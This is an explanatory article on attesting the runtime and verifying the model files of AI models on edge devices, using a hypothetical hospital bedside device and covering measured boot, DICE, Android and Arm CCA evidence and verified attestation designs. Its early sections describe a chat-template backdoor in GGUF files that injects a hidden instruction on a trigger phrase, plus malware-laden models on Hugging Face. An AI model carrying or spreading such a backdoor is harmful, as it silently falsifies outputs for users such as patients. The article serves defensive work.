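# Runtime attestation and artifact provenance for AI models on edge devices

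## What an edge device has to show about its program and its model

Runtime attestation and artifact provenance are two ways of checking an AI model that runs on a device the model's maker does not control. In attestation, protected hardware or firmware in the device signs a statement of what software the device has loaded, and another party checks that statement. Artifact provenance is a signed record of who released the model's files, from which inputs and by which process. Both techniques predate the current interest in AI, but they matter for AI models because phones, cameras, gateways and medical instruments now run models themselves instead of sending their data to a remote server.

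### The device, the program and the files

An edge device is a computer that sits close to the people or sensors that supply its data. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on the security of edge devices, defines them by their limited computing power, memory, battery and storage. Because of these limits, models are usually trained on a large server and then compressed, and the device only performs inference, which means running the model on new data to obtain an output. Local inference gives faster results and uses less network capacity. It also keeps data on the device, which matters in health care and finance, where regulation often restricts sending sensitive data to outside servers. However, it reduces oversight. A cloud company controls the servers on which its models run, whereas the maker of a device in someone's pocket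 or on a hospital ward knows only what the device reports about its software.

The inference runtime, or runtime, is the program that loads a model and computes its outputs. llama.cpp, an open-source runtime written in C and C++, runs language models on a wide range of hardware, including Apple's Arm-based chips. Microcontrollers use much smaller runtimes such as TFLite Micro.

A model artifact is any file that the runtime loads in order to run a model. The largest part is the weights, the numbers set during training. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model operates on, and a configuration gives the model's dimensions. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, may also adjust the model for a task. Conversational language models also need a chat template, a program that the runtime executes at every request to arrange the messages into the format used in training. The GGUF format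 packs weights, tokenizer, configuration and template into one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for open models.

Most of these are quantized files, in which each weight takes up fewer bits than in the original. According to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4.9 GB in the common format Q4_K_M, at some loss of accuracy. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the tool divides the weights into small blocks and stores a low-bit code for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. Q4_K_M is nominally a 4-bit format but averages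 4.9 bits per weight, partly because of the scales. A quantized file shares hardly any bytes with its original, and usually someone else made it. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers typically release the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the files that people run.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. In November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, described five malicious models on Hugging Face. Two days later Cornelißen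 (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked whether Ollama, a popular tool and library for running models locally, still offered one of them. Without downloading the model, Cornelißen requested Ollama's list of the model's parts and their hashes and found that one SHA-256 value matched the malicious file's. The comparison worked only because Düzgün had already identified that file as malicious. A hash alone doesn't show who made a file or whether it is safe. In attestation, a hash of code or data taken before the device uses it is called a measurement.

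A digital signature links a hash to its signer. The signer computes the signature from the hash with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. To identify the holder, an authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a certain person, company or device. In model signing, the signature covers a list of the hashes of a model's files.

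Secure boot uses signatures to control what a device starts. At power-on, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. If a signature fails, the device refuses to start that program. No earlier code checks the code in read-only memory, so anyone relying on the device has to trust that code and the hardware beneath it, which together form the root of trust. Secure boot does not tell a remote party what the device started. To provide that information, each stage can also measure the next and pass the result on for signing. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference model of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), illustrate such a chain from read-only memory through the bootloader to the operating system. They note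 that the operating system could measure an application in turn. The inference runtime is such an application, so the measurements cover it only if someone extends the chain to include it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor and memory that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. On Arm chips it is usually TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and its applications, and a secure world for keys, attestation code and other sensitive functions. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and code that must be correct for a security claim to hold. Engineers try to keep it small because every added line may contain a flaw. Large models are hard to fit into a TEE with a small TCB. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a design for verifiable inference on microcontrollers, reports that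 these chips have tens of kilobytes of protected working memory, while even compact models need orders of magnitude more.

### A bedside device in a clinic

Suppose a clinic keeps a small computer with an Arm processor at a patient's bedside. It uses an 8-billion-parameter language model, stored in a 4-bit file of about 5 GB, to draft notes on the patient's condition, and sends them to the hospital's server. The server should enter a note into the medical record only after receiving proof of which program and model produced it.

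The figures are based on the 8-billion-parameter version of *Llama 3*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its weights form 32 layers, which process the text one after another. Arm publishes a guide to running Llama 3.1 8B with llama.cpp on an Arm processor with at least four cores and 8 GB of memory, which makes the bedside device's memory plausible. But the guide is for servers, and Arm tested it on a large cloud machine, so it doesn't show how fast the bedside device would run the model.

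Birkholz and colleagues mention a similar safeguard in the opposite direction, in which a health-care system refuses to send patient records to a machine whose state it cannot verify. An ordinary log would not be enough for the clinic. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for a standard on edge AI, notes that regulated fields increasingly need an audit trail of which model produced which output. It adds that server logs are self-certified, because the organization that writes them also controls the system that could alter them. A log on the bedside device has the same defect, since anyone who takes over the device's operating system can rewrite the log.

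### Two questions with separate answers

The hospital has to check that the runtime is genuine and unmodified, and that the model files are the ones the publisher released. Two cases show why confirming one does not confirm the other.

Fogel and colleagues changed the chat template inside GGUF files without altering the weights or the runtime. Their template looks for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If the phrase is there, the template places a hidden instruction ahead of everything else the model reads. If not, its output is identical to that of the original template. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. Across eighteen models and four runtimes, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while performance on ordinary questions showed no measurable drop. Each runtime executed the template that came with the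 model, as designed. On the clinic's device, a template that reacted to the name of one drug could falsify the notes on every patient who takes it, and both a measurement of llama.cpp and a hash of the weights alone would still match their known-good values. Only a check that covers the whole file would reveal the change.

The reverse happened in December 2024 to ultralytics, a Python library that runs the YOLO family of image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) recounts that an attacker broke into the automated process that builds and publishes the library, and four versions went out with malicious code. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that the code was absent from the public source and downloaded a cryptocurrency miner whenever a program created a YOLO model. The attack did not involve the model's weights,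 so a valid signature on them would not have warned the user. This attacker wanted computing power, but code in the same position could have altered the model's detections.

The case also shows that a package can be harmful even when its provenance records are correct. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, had signed records of how packages reached it, and investigators learned from these that the first malicious releases had come through the project's normal publishing process. The attacker published the second round with an old access token, and those releases were detectable because they had no such records.

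Even if the device shows that it has the correct runtime and model file, the hospital cannot be fully confident in a particular note. Kiri and colleagues stress that attestation shows what software a device has installed but does not guarantee what the device then computes. Malware could leave the runtime and model file in place and send the server a forged note. To rule this out, the device must provide proof of execution, which is evidence that a given program ran to completion and produced a given output.

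### Who might interfere

The value of these checks depends on the attacker. Some attackers need no access to the device, because they can replace a download on its way to the clinic or upload a doctored copy to a hub under a convincing name. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a May 2026 imitation of an OpenAI model that copied the original's description almost word for word and included a script that installed a program for stealing passwords and other data. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number the attackers had probably inflated. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan behind the model data and later changed the chat template so that the model would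 print the command to unpack it. The scan could find only what its rules recognized, so it may have missed others. An attacker on the hub lacks the publisher's private key and cannot produce a valid signature in the publisher's name, but this protects the clinic only if it checks for one.

Malware that controls the operating system is a more direct threat. Kiri and colleagues assume it can read and change everything in the normal world and intercept, replay or forge messages between the device and the outside. It may alter the runtime in memory after the stored file has passed a check. It cannot reach the secure world unless the code there has an exploitable flaw.

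A reseller or owner has physical possession of the device and enough time to install a different operating system, overwrite the storage, put in a cheaper model or copy the model out of unprotected memory. Birkholz and colleagues include the case of a manufacturer that hides its model from its own customers. Research has concentrated on model theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers in their review dealt with theft of intellectual property, as did half of the proposed defences. A defence that keeps a model secret does not necessarily show a third party that the model is the right one. Many of the protections proposed for edge devices therefore meet a different need from the hospital's.

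A physical attacker with laboratory equipment can do more than an ordinary owner. Measuring power consumption or timing may reveal a secret key, disturbing the voltage at the right moment may make the processor skip a check, and some attackers open the chip itself. An attacker who extracts the private key a device uses to sign its attestations can sign false ones on any other machine. Kiri and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis, in line with what they describe as the standard threat model for TrustZone on microcontrollers. Whether these attacks matter to the clinic depends on whether an attacker would steal a bedside device, or buy one of the same type, to work on it undisturbed.

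If the publisher is dishonest, a model can pass all the checks described so far and still be harmful, because the signature is genuine. Liu and Tsai distinguish two cases. In the first, the developer builds harmful behaviour into the original weights, so every faithful copy contains it. In the second, the developer is honest, but the person who makes the quantized file substitutes something else and signs that. The signature then proves where the file came from, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights. The second case matters for the clinic, whose 5 GB file may well come from someone other than the model's developer. The remedy Liu and Tsai examine is re-derivation, in which a third party makes the quantized file again from the disclosed inputs and compares the bytes.

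### What different kinds of research can establish

Work on these mechanisms ranges from standards documents to scans of public hubs, and the results are not equally strong evidence for every question. The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues is an informational IETF document, not an Internet standard. It defines terms and roles, and a product can use both and still be insecure. Kiri and colleagues built their design on one development board and measured a delay of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, per inference. This is good evidence that the design works on a microcontroller with a small model, but weak evidence about a 5 GB language model on a larger processor.

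Liu and Tsai surveyed 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used in quantization. Some files can still be reproduced without that record. When they tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four repositories, supplying settings that the publishers had left out, seven came out identical to the published ones on x86 processors, the type in most PCs.

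| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which roles, messages and checks a conforming system has | Whether products conform, or whether the design withstands attack |
| Formal proof | That a mathematical model of a protocol has a stated property under stated assumptions | That the assumptions hold, or that real code and chips match the model |
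| Prototype | That a design works on particular hardware, and at what cost | How it performs on other hardware, or against attacks its designers left out |
| Rebuilding experiment | That a published file follows byte for byte from known inputs | That the inputs are harmless; a failed rebuild does not prove tampering |
| Attack study | That an attack succeeds under the conditions described | How often attackers use it; a failed attack does not prove safety |
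| Field measurement | How common a practice or fault was in a sample at a given date | Its causes, or the cases that the method of detection misses |

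## How a device proves which software it is running

Malware on the bedside device can forge notes and logs, so attestation relies on a part of the device that the malware cannot reach. Birkholz and colleagues call the software under examination the target environment. An attesting environment, isolated from it, measures that software and signs the measurements with the attestation key. On the clinic's device, the target environment would be the operating system, llama.cpp and the model file, and the attesting environment could be a TEE or a separate security chip. The two must be isolated because a target environment that could read the attestation key could sign false measurements of itself.

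### The parties to an attestation

The device as a whole is the attester. The verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party, here the hospital's record server, acts on the outcome. Separating these two roles means the record server doesn't have to interpret evidence that differs between chip makers. The verifier can translate the evidence into a common form, which may be as simple as a yes or no, and sign the result. The server then only has to recognize the verifier's signature.

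The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the device measures and signs correctly. The endorsement is typically a certificate for the public half of the attestation key, whose private half exists only inside the hardware. The verifier also needs known-good measurements, which come from reference value providers. The clinic would get the firmware measurements from the chip maker, those for the kernel (the core of the operating system) from whoever builds the operating system image, those for the runtime from whoever compiles llama.cpp, and those for the model from its publisher.

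An endorsement usually covers every device of a type, so it does not show that a particular device belongs to the hospital. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. An attacker who bought the same model of bedside computer could also obtain valid evidence from it. The hospital can guard against this by registering the public keys of its own devices and accepting no others.

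Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the record server. It can show the same result to several servers, but the result becomes less current over time. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the record server, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it and waits for an answer. The hospital can also run the verifier on the record server itself, so that no outside service has to be available when a note arrives.

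### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the hospital runs its own verifier. Before it accepts notes from the bedside device, the two go through the following steps.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and sends it to the device.
2. The attesting environment collects the measurements. It may have taken some of them at power-on and may take others now.
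3. It signs the measurements and the nonce together with the attestation key. The device returns this evidence along with the certificate for the key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then follows the certificate chain upwards, checking that each certificate has a valid signature from the next, until it reaches a root certificate that it already holds. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of these keys.
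5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with its reference values. Its policy may require an exact match, membership of a list of approved versions, or a value within a range.
6. The record server receives the result and accepts or refuses the device's notes. Until it has a valid result, it treats the device as untrustworthy.

Without the nonce, malware could store evidence from before the infection and send it again later. The nonce proves that the attesting environment made the signature after the verifier sent the request. It does not prove that the measurements are equally recent, because the attesting environment may sign values that it stored at power-on. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot trust an outside one. A third option is a number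 that a central service periodically sends to all devices and verifiers, so that the verifier does not have to track a separate nonce for each device.

The hospital still needs a way to connect the attested device with a particular note. Usually, software on the device generates a second key pair, and the attesting environment includes the public key, or its hash, in the signed evidence. The device then signs each note with the matching private key. This lets the hospital tell that a note came from the environment that passed attestation, but not that the model wrote it.

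### Measured boot and the extend rule

The measurements taken at power-on present a difficulty. The bootloader measures the kernel, but a malicious bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel and of itself. Measured boot solves this with a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. The register starts at zero, and the only permitted operation is to extend it:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

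Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the two values are joined end to end. On the clinic's device, each stage from the code in read-only memory onwards extends the register with the measurement of the next. If the bootloader, the kernel and llama.cpp have the measurements mB, mK and mL, the register takes these values:

- R0 = 0
- R1 = H(R0 || mB)
- R2 = H(R1 || mK)
- R3 = H(R2 || mL)

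The evidence contains R3. The verifier knows mB, mK and mL from its reference values, repeats the calculation and compares the result.

If an attacker replaces the bootloader with one whose measurement is mB′, the code in read-only memory records mB′ before the new bootloader runs, so the register holds R1′ = H(0 || mB′). The malicious bootloader can then submit any values it likes. If it submits the genuine kernel's measurement, the register becomes H(R1′ || mK), which differs from R2 because R1′ differs from R1. To hide the change, it would have to find a value x for which H(R1′ || x) equals R2, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Submitting a longer series of values doesn't help, since the last one would have to produce R2 in the same way. A restart sets the register back to zero, but the code in read-only memory then records mB′ again.

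Starting from the root of trust, each component measures only the next one. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the genuine kernel after it has started, the kernel can submit the correct value of mL while starting a different program, and R3 would still match its expected value.

The register contains one number, however many programs the device has measured into it. When the expected sequence varies, the device also has to send a log of the individual measurements, which the verifier uses to recompute the register. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would make the recomputed value wrong. In Arm firmware, for example, a component's register contains H(0 || H(component)) when the component starts, but if the device then updates the component without restarting, the verifier needs a log of the updates to reconstruct the value (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, *Arm's Confidential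 Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, 2026).

In PCs the register usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. A TPM does not measure anything itself. Birkholz and colleagues therefore count the firmware that sends it measurements as part of the attesting environment, and the verifier has to trust both the TPM and the firmware.

### DICE: an identity derived from the first code

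Small devices often have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme of the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group, needs only a secret value in the chip and a way to lock it. The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, the unique device secret (UDS). At power-on, code in read-only memory hashes the first program that it is about to start and combines the hash with the secret. In its simplest form the calculation is:

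CDI = H(UDS || H(first program))

The result, the compound device identifier (CDI), goes to the first program. Before that program starts, the hardware blocks all access to the UDS, and the block lasts until the next restart.

The first program derives a key pair from the CDI. The same code on the same chip always produces the same key pair, which serves as the device's identity. The manufacturer certifies the public key. If an attacker changes the first program, its hash changes, and so do the CDI and the key pair. The altered program cannot sign with the old key or recalculate it, because it cannot access the UDS. The device still starts, but its new public key is not certified.

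Later stages work in a similar way. The first program hashes the second, derives a new secret for it from the CDI and that hash, and issues a certificate that contains the second program's measurement. It erases its own secrets before the second program starts. This produces a certificate chain with one measured stage per certificate. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a device can place evidence in such a certificate and present it while setting up an encrypted connection.

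A legitimate update to the first program also changes the device's identity and requires a new certificate, so designers keep this program small and change it rarely. If a flaw in it reveals the CDI, an attacker can sign as that device until the program changes.

### What an Android certificate contains

On Android, an app begins attestation by asking the phone's protected hardware to generate a key pair and supplying a challenge from its server. The hardware returns a certificate for the new public key, signed with an attestation key. According to Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the official specification, an extension in this certificate describes the key and the state of the device when it generated the key. If the clinic's device ran Android, the hospital's nonce would serve as the challenge. The verification steps in Android Developers' *Implement hardware-backed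 attestation for digital credentials* include checking that the challenge in the certificate matches the one the server issued, which prevents replay.

The certificate's security level shows where the private key is stored. "Software" means that only the operating system protects the key. "TrustedEnvironment" means a TEE, which the specification describes as highly resistant to remote attacks but only moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware. "StrongBox" means a separate secure chip that is highly resistant to both, which matters for a device that could be stolen from a clinic.

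The boot state has four possible values. "Verified" means that every stage passed its signature check, starting from a key that the manufacturer built in. "SelfSigned" means the same, except that the owner installed the starting key. "Unverified" means that the bootloader is unlocked and anyone can change the software, and "Failed" means that the check did not succeed. The certificate also contains a hash of the starting key and a digest of all data that Android's Verified Boot protects. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, publishes the hashes of its starting keys so that services can accept its system as well as the manufacturer's. A hospital that built its own Android image could publish its key hashes too.

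The patch level gives the year and month of the latest security update, and newer certificates list separate patch levels for the kernel and the vendor's software. GrapheneOS notes that the hardware signs the operating system's patch level, so even an attacker who takes control of the operating system after startup cannot easily falsify it.

The evidence for the app's identity is weaker. The certificate contains the app's package name and version and the hashes of its signing certificates, but no hash of the app's code. The Android Open Source Project describes this field as the platform's "belief" about which apps may use the key, because the operating system supplies it. Malware that took over the operating system could falsify the field. If llama.cpp were part of the hospital's app, the certificate would therefore show which developer signed the app, provided the operating system was intact.

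The verifier must also check the root certificate, because the trustworthiness of an attestation depends on it, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. GrapheneOS adds that a verifier must accept the extension only at the correct position in the certificate chain. Otherwise an attacker could use a genuine attested key to sign another certificate that falsely describes a device. For higher security, GrapheneOS also recommends pinning, in which the server registers a device's key at first contact and accepts only that device afterwards. Pinning limits the damage if attestation keys leak from other devices, and it suits the clinic, which can register each device before putting it at a bedside.

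### What an Arm CCA token contains

A realm is a protected virtual machine under Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The ordinary operating system and the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, give the realm memory and processor time but cannot read or change its contents. TrustZone sets aside a fixed part of the memory, whereas a realm can use as much as the device has free, which makes it a candidate for a 5 GB model. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for running AI agents in realms. It reports that no commercial CCA hardware existed at the time, so the prototype used a substitute implementation on an ordinary development board.

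Frost and colleagues specify the evidence that such a chip should produce. Their document is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and some passages are unfinished. The evidence consists of a platform token and a realm token. The platform token describes the chip and its firmware, and an isolated hardware root of trust signs it. The realm token describes the virtual machine, and in the reference design it is signed by the Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that manages realms. The realm token has the following main fields.

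| Field | Content | Use for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 64 bytes supplied with the request for the token | Holds the nonce, or a hash of the nonce and a public key for signing notes |
| Personalization value | 64 bytes set when the realm is created | Distinguishes realms that start from the same image |
| Initial measurement | Combined hash of the realm's memory and state before it starts | Identifies the operating system, runtime and anything else in the image |
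| Four extensible measurements | Registers that software in the realm can extend | Can identify files that the realm loads later |
| Hash algorithm | Name of the hash function | Needed to recompute the measurements |
| Realm public key | Public half of the key that signs the realm token | Connects the realm token to the platform token |

The two tokens must be linked, or an attacker could combine a genuine platform token with a forged realm token. The platform token's nonce field therefore contains a hash of the realm public key. The verifier checks the platform token's signature with a key from the manufacturer, confirms that the hash matches the public key in the realm token, and then uses that public key to check the realm token's signature. *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), a related draft, covers the reference values and keys that the verifier needs.

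The platform token also shows whether the chip is in its normal secured state or in a debugging state, which would expose otherwise protected memory. It lists the measurement and signer of each firmware component. Frost and colleagues say the verifier can either require a known measurement or accept any component from a known signer. The hospital has to make the same choice for the model.

### How the model gets into the evidence

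Neither the Android certificate nor the realm token has a field for an AI model. A model appears in the evidence only if someone links it to a value these formats do record. A realm offers three ways to do this, which differ in how much work they require and how precisely they identify the model.

The most direct way to measure the model file is to put it in the image from which the realm starts. The initial measurement then covers the operating system, the runtime, the weights and the chat template in a single value, so the doctored template of Fogel and colleagues would change that value. The firmware measures everything before any software in the realm runs, so the hospital does not have to rely on that software to measure the file correctly.

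The drawback for the clinic is the size of the file. CCA adds memory to a realm in 4 KB blocks, and a 4.9 GB model fills about 1.2 million of them. Hashing them takes about 5 seconds at 1 GB per second and 49 seconds at 100 MB per second. The image also occupies the realm's memory, so if the runtime made a second copy of the weights, the two copies would need 9.8 GB on a device that has 8 GB. Every security fix for the kernel or llama.cpp changes the initial measurement, so the hospital must obtain a new reference value and distribute a new 5 GB image, even if the model is the same.

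A secret model cannot go into the initial image, because the ordinary operating system handles the image before the realm starts. Abdollahi and colleagues solve this by starting the realm from a public image. The model's owner checks the realm's token and only then sends the weights over an encrypted connection. The owner knows which model the realm received, but a third party such as the hospital cannot tell from the token. The hospital would know if it sent the model itself, but sending a 4.9 GB model takes about six and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second. Birkholz and colleagues mention a variant that transfers less data, in which the device already has an encrypted copy and receives only the key.

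Android has an equivalent of the image method. Whoever builds the operating system can place the model in a partition that Verified Boot protects, and the digest in the certificate then covers it. A-SIT Plus, a developer of attestation software, explains that Android checks the data in these partitions during execution as well as at startup. Android would therefore detect a later change to the stored file. But a new model requires a new system image, and some devices accept older images, so an attacker might be able to reinstall one with an outdated model.

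The second way leaves the model on ordinary storage. The realm starts from a small image that contains a loader and the runtime. The loader copies the model file into the realm's memory, hashes it and extends one of the four registers with the result. If the register was zero before, it now contains H(0 || H(model file)), which the hospital can calculate in advance. A new model changes only this reference value, and a fix for llama.cpp changes only the initial measurement. The loader still has to read and hash 4.9 GB at every start.

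The hospital can rely on the register only if the initial measurement shows a loader it recognizes, because any program in a realm can extend a register with the hash of the correct file and then load a different one. The loader must hash the copy that the runtime will use, since malware could swap the stored file between the check and its use. It must also hash every other file that affects the output, such as an adapter or a separate chat template. The register stays at zero until the loader extends it with these hashes, so the hospital must reject evidence from before that point.

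Registers become harder to use when a realm loads several models in succession, because each model extends the register's value and the verifier needs a log to work out what was loaded. In April 2026 Arm developers proposed a change to Linux that would let software in a realm read and extend these registers. Gunthorpe (2026), replying on the Linux kernel mailing list, objected that extension without a log is "very hard to build an entire attestation system around". He asked for a common interface that would also handle logs, signed reports and certificates. This is one reviewer's opinion, and it matters less for the bedside device, which loads one model per start and has a predictable register value, than it would for a device that switches between models during the day.

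An Android app has no such register. It could hash the model file and sign the hash with its attested key, but the hospital would have only the app's own report of the hash, which is reliable as long as the operating system is intact.

The third way is for the loader to refuse any model without a valid signature. The image contains the publisher's public key, and the loader checks the signature and the file hashes before it passes the model to the runtime. The evidence identifies the loader, and the hospital infers that the running model has the publisher's signature. The publisher can release improved versions without the hospital having to change its reference values. The loader also stops a doctored file when the device is offline, whereas a register only records what happened. Hashing takes as long as before, because the signature covers hashes of the complete files.

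The evidence identifies only the signer, and a publisher may sign many models. A withdrawn older version would pass, as would a smaller model from the same publisher that nobody has tested on clinical notes. Anyone who steals the publisher's private key can sign a model that the loader accepts. The code that checks signatures also becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

For the clinic, the best choice is probably a loader that both checks the signature and extends a register. The loader has to hash the file to check the signature anyway, and adding the hash to the register takes almost no extra time. It then blocks unsigned files immediately, and the hospital can see which signed file is in use. Building the model into the image makes more sense for a device whose software and model rarely change, because the larger updates are then less of a burden than a more complicated loader.

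### What a valid result does not show

If all measurements match the reference values, the device has loaded the same bytes that produced those values, including any flaws in them. When the developers of llama.cpp fix a security hole, the old version continues to pass until the hospital removes its reference value. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence reveals which devices run vulnerable firmware, which can help an attacker. They recommend that devices send evidence only to verifiers they have reason to trust.

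A match also does not show how well the model behaves, such as how often it confuses two drugs. If the hospital calculated its reference value from a doctored download, the doctored file would pass and the genuine one would fail.

The evidence may also leave out components that affect the result. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which each part produces its own evidence and one part collects it for the verifier. Their example is a large network router, but the same applies to a bedside computer that runs its model on a separate AI accelerator. Measurements of the main processor's software would not cover the accelerator's own firmware.

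Finally, the device may have changed since the measurement. An attacker who exploits a flaw in llama.cpp after the model has loaded can alter the program or the weights in memory, while the registers keep their old values. A new nonce does not help, because the device would sign the same old measurements again. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the state can change immediately after a device produces evidence, and aim only to keep the evidence acceptably recent. On Android the evidence can be months old, since the certificate describes the device when it generated the key, and the app may keep using that key. Hashing the weights again would give a more recent measurement of them, but the device would have to read 4.9 GB each time.

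More frequent measurement would still not show how a particular note was produced. The hospital needs proof of execution for that, and Kiri and colleagues set out what it requires. The verifier sends a challenge and specifies the program to run. The root of trust monitors the execution and aborts it if anything interferes. It signs a statement only if the program finishes. The statement covers the challenge, the program, its starting point, its input and its output. The verifier accepts the output only if all of these match what it requested and received.

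## What has been proved about attestation protocols

The security of an attestation depends on details such as whether malware can interrupt the measurement code and read its key. Researchers have settled such questions for a few designs by formal verification. They describe the system mathematically, state the property it should have and check by computer that it holds. A model checker examines every state the system can reach, while a theorem prover derives the property from others already established. Most of this work concerns microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, though one study covers the firmware that protects realms on larger Arm processors.

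### VRASED: a correct measurement of memory

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, built and verified VRASED, an attestation design for the MSP430. This 16-bit microcontroller can address about 64 KB of memory. The device and the verifier share a secret key K, so the device doesn't sign its evidence. Instead it computes an HMAC, a hash that only a holder of the key can produce:

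token = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory)

KDF is a function that derives a one-time key from K and the verifier's challenge. The attestation code and K sit in read-only memory, and a small hardware module monitors the processor's signals. The module restarts the chip if other software tries to read K, if an interrupt occurs while the attestation code is running, or if a program jumps into the middle of that code. It also restarts the chip if direct memory access (DMA), which lets other components read and write memory without the processor, is active during attestation.

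The work contains two main theorems. The soundness theorem states that if the attestation code starts when the memory has content M and finishes without a restart, the token is the correct HMAC of M, so malware cannot escape detection by moving around in memory during the calculation. The security theorem states that an attacker who controls all other software on the device has only a negligible chance of producing a valid token for content that the memory did not have.

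Both theorems assume that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the attestation code correctly, since no verified compiler existed for this chip. The security theorem also assumes that nobody can forge an HMAC without the key, and it does not cover physical attacks. Even so, the method exposed a mistake in an earlier design, SMART, which treated switching off interrupts as instantaneous and so left a short period in which an attacker could obtain the key.

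VRASED increases the number of logic cells in the chip by 6.3%. Attesting 4 KB takes 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz.

### The gap between check and use

A correct measurement describes the memory at the moment it is taken. If the loader on the clinic's device hashes the weights at 9:00 and an attacker changes them in memory at 9:01, the evidence the device signs at 9:05 is still valid, but it no longer describes the model that writes the next note.

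VRASED measures memory anew at every request, but malware can restore the original content just before each measurement, which is a "time of check, time of use" (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that attest once a day. Malware could falsify the readings all day and put the genuine program back before the check. It would not need to know the schedule, because it could detect the attestation request when it arrived.

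The RATA design adds a hardware module that records when the program memory last changed. The record sits in protected memory, and the attestation covers it. If the last change is later than the last update the verifier authorized, the verifier knows that something has altered the program since that update, even if the current content is correct. One version of RATA needs a read-only clock synchronized with the verifier. The other works without a clock, but the device must be able to check that attestation requests come from the verifier. For both versions, the researchers proved that malware cannot hide a temporary change if the hardware meets a list of formal rules. They used a model checker to confirm that their implementation meets those rules.

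RATA adds a small amount of hardware and, in the paper's measurements, doesn't slow down attestation. It usually makes attestation much faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed since the last full check only has to authenticate the short record, which takes the same time however large the memory is.

RATA detects changes but does not prevent them. If the clinic's device had such a record for its weights, the hospital would learn at 9:05 that they had changed at 9:01, and it could discard the notes written since then. However, RATA monitors only program memory, which is enough to catch altered code because these chips can run instructions only from there. A language model's weights are data, so a monitor for them would have to cover a different part of memory. The idea suits weights well, since nothing should write to them after loading, but the theorem does not cover them.

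### Proof of execution

Even with RATA, the hospital would know only that the right program had been in memory the whole time, not that it had written the note. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with a design first called VAPE and later APEX. It builds on VRASED and works in four steps.

1. **Request.** The verifier sends a fresh challenge, names the program to run and specifies where in memory the output should go. It can also send the program itself.
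2. **Monitored execution.** The device stores the challenge and the memory boundaries, then starts the program. When the processor reaches the program's first instruction, the hardware sets a one-bit flag called EXEC to 1. No software can write to this flag. The hardware resets it to 0 if an interrupt occurs, if the processor leaves the program before the last instruction, or if DMA is active during the run. It also does so if anything changes the code or the challenge, or if anything other than the program changes the output.
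3. **Token.** VRASED's attestation code computes an HMAC over the program, its output, the memory boundaries, the challenge and the flag.
4. **Check.** The verifier calculates the HMAC it expects for the requested program, the received output, its own challenge and EXEC = 1. It accepts the output only if the two values match.

The rules for the flag are short logical formulas. One of them is:

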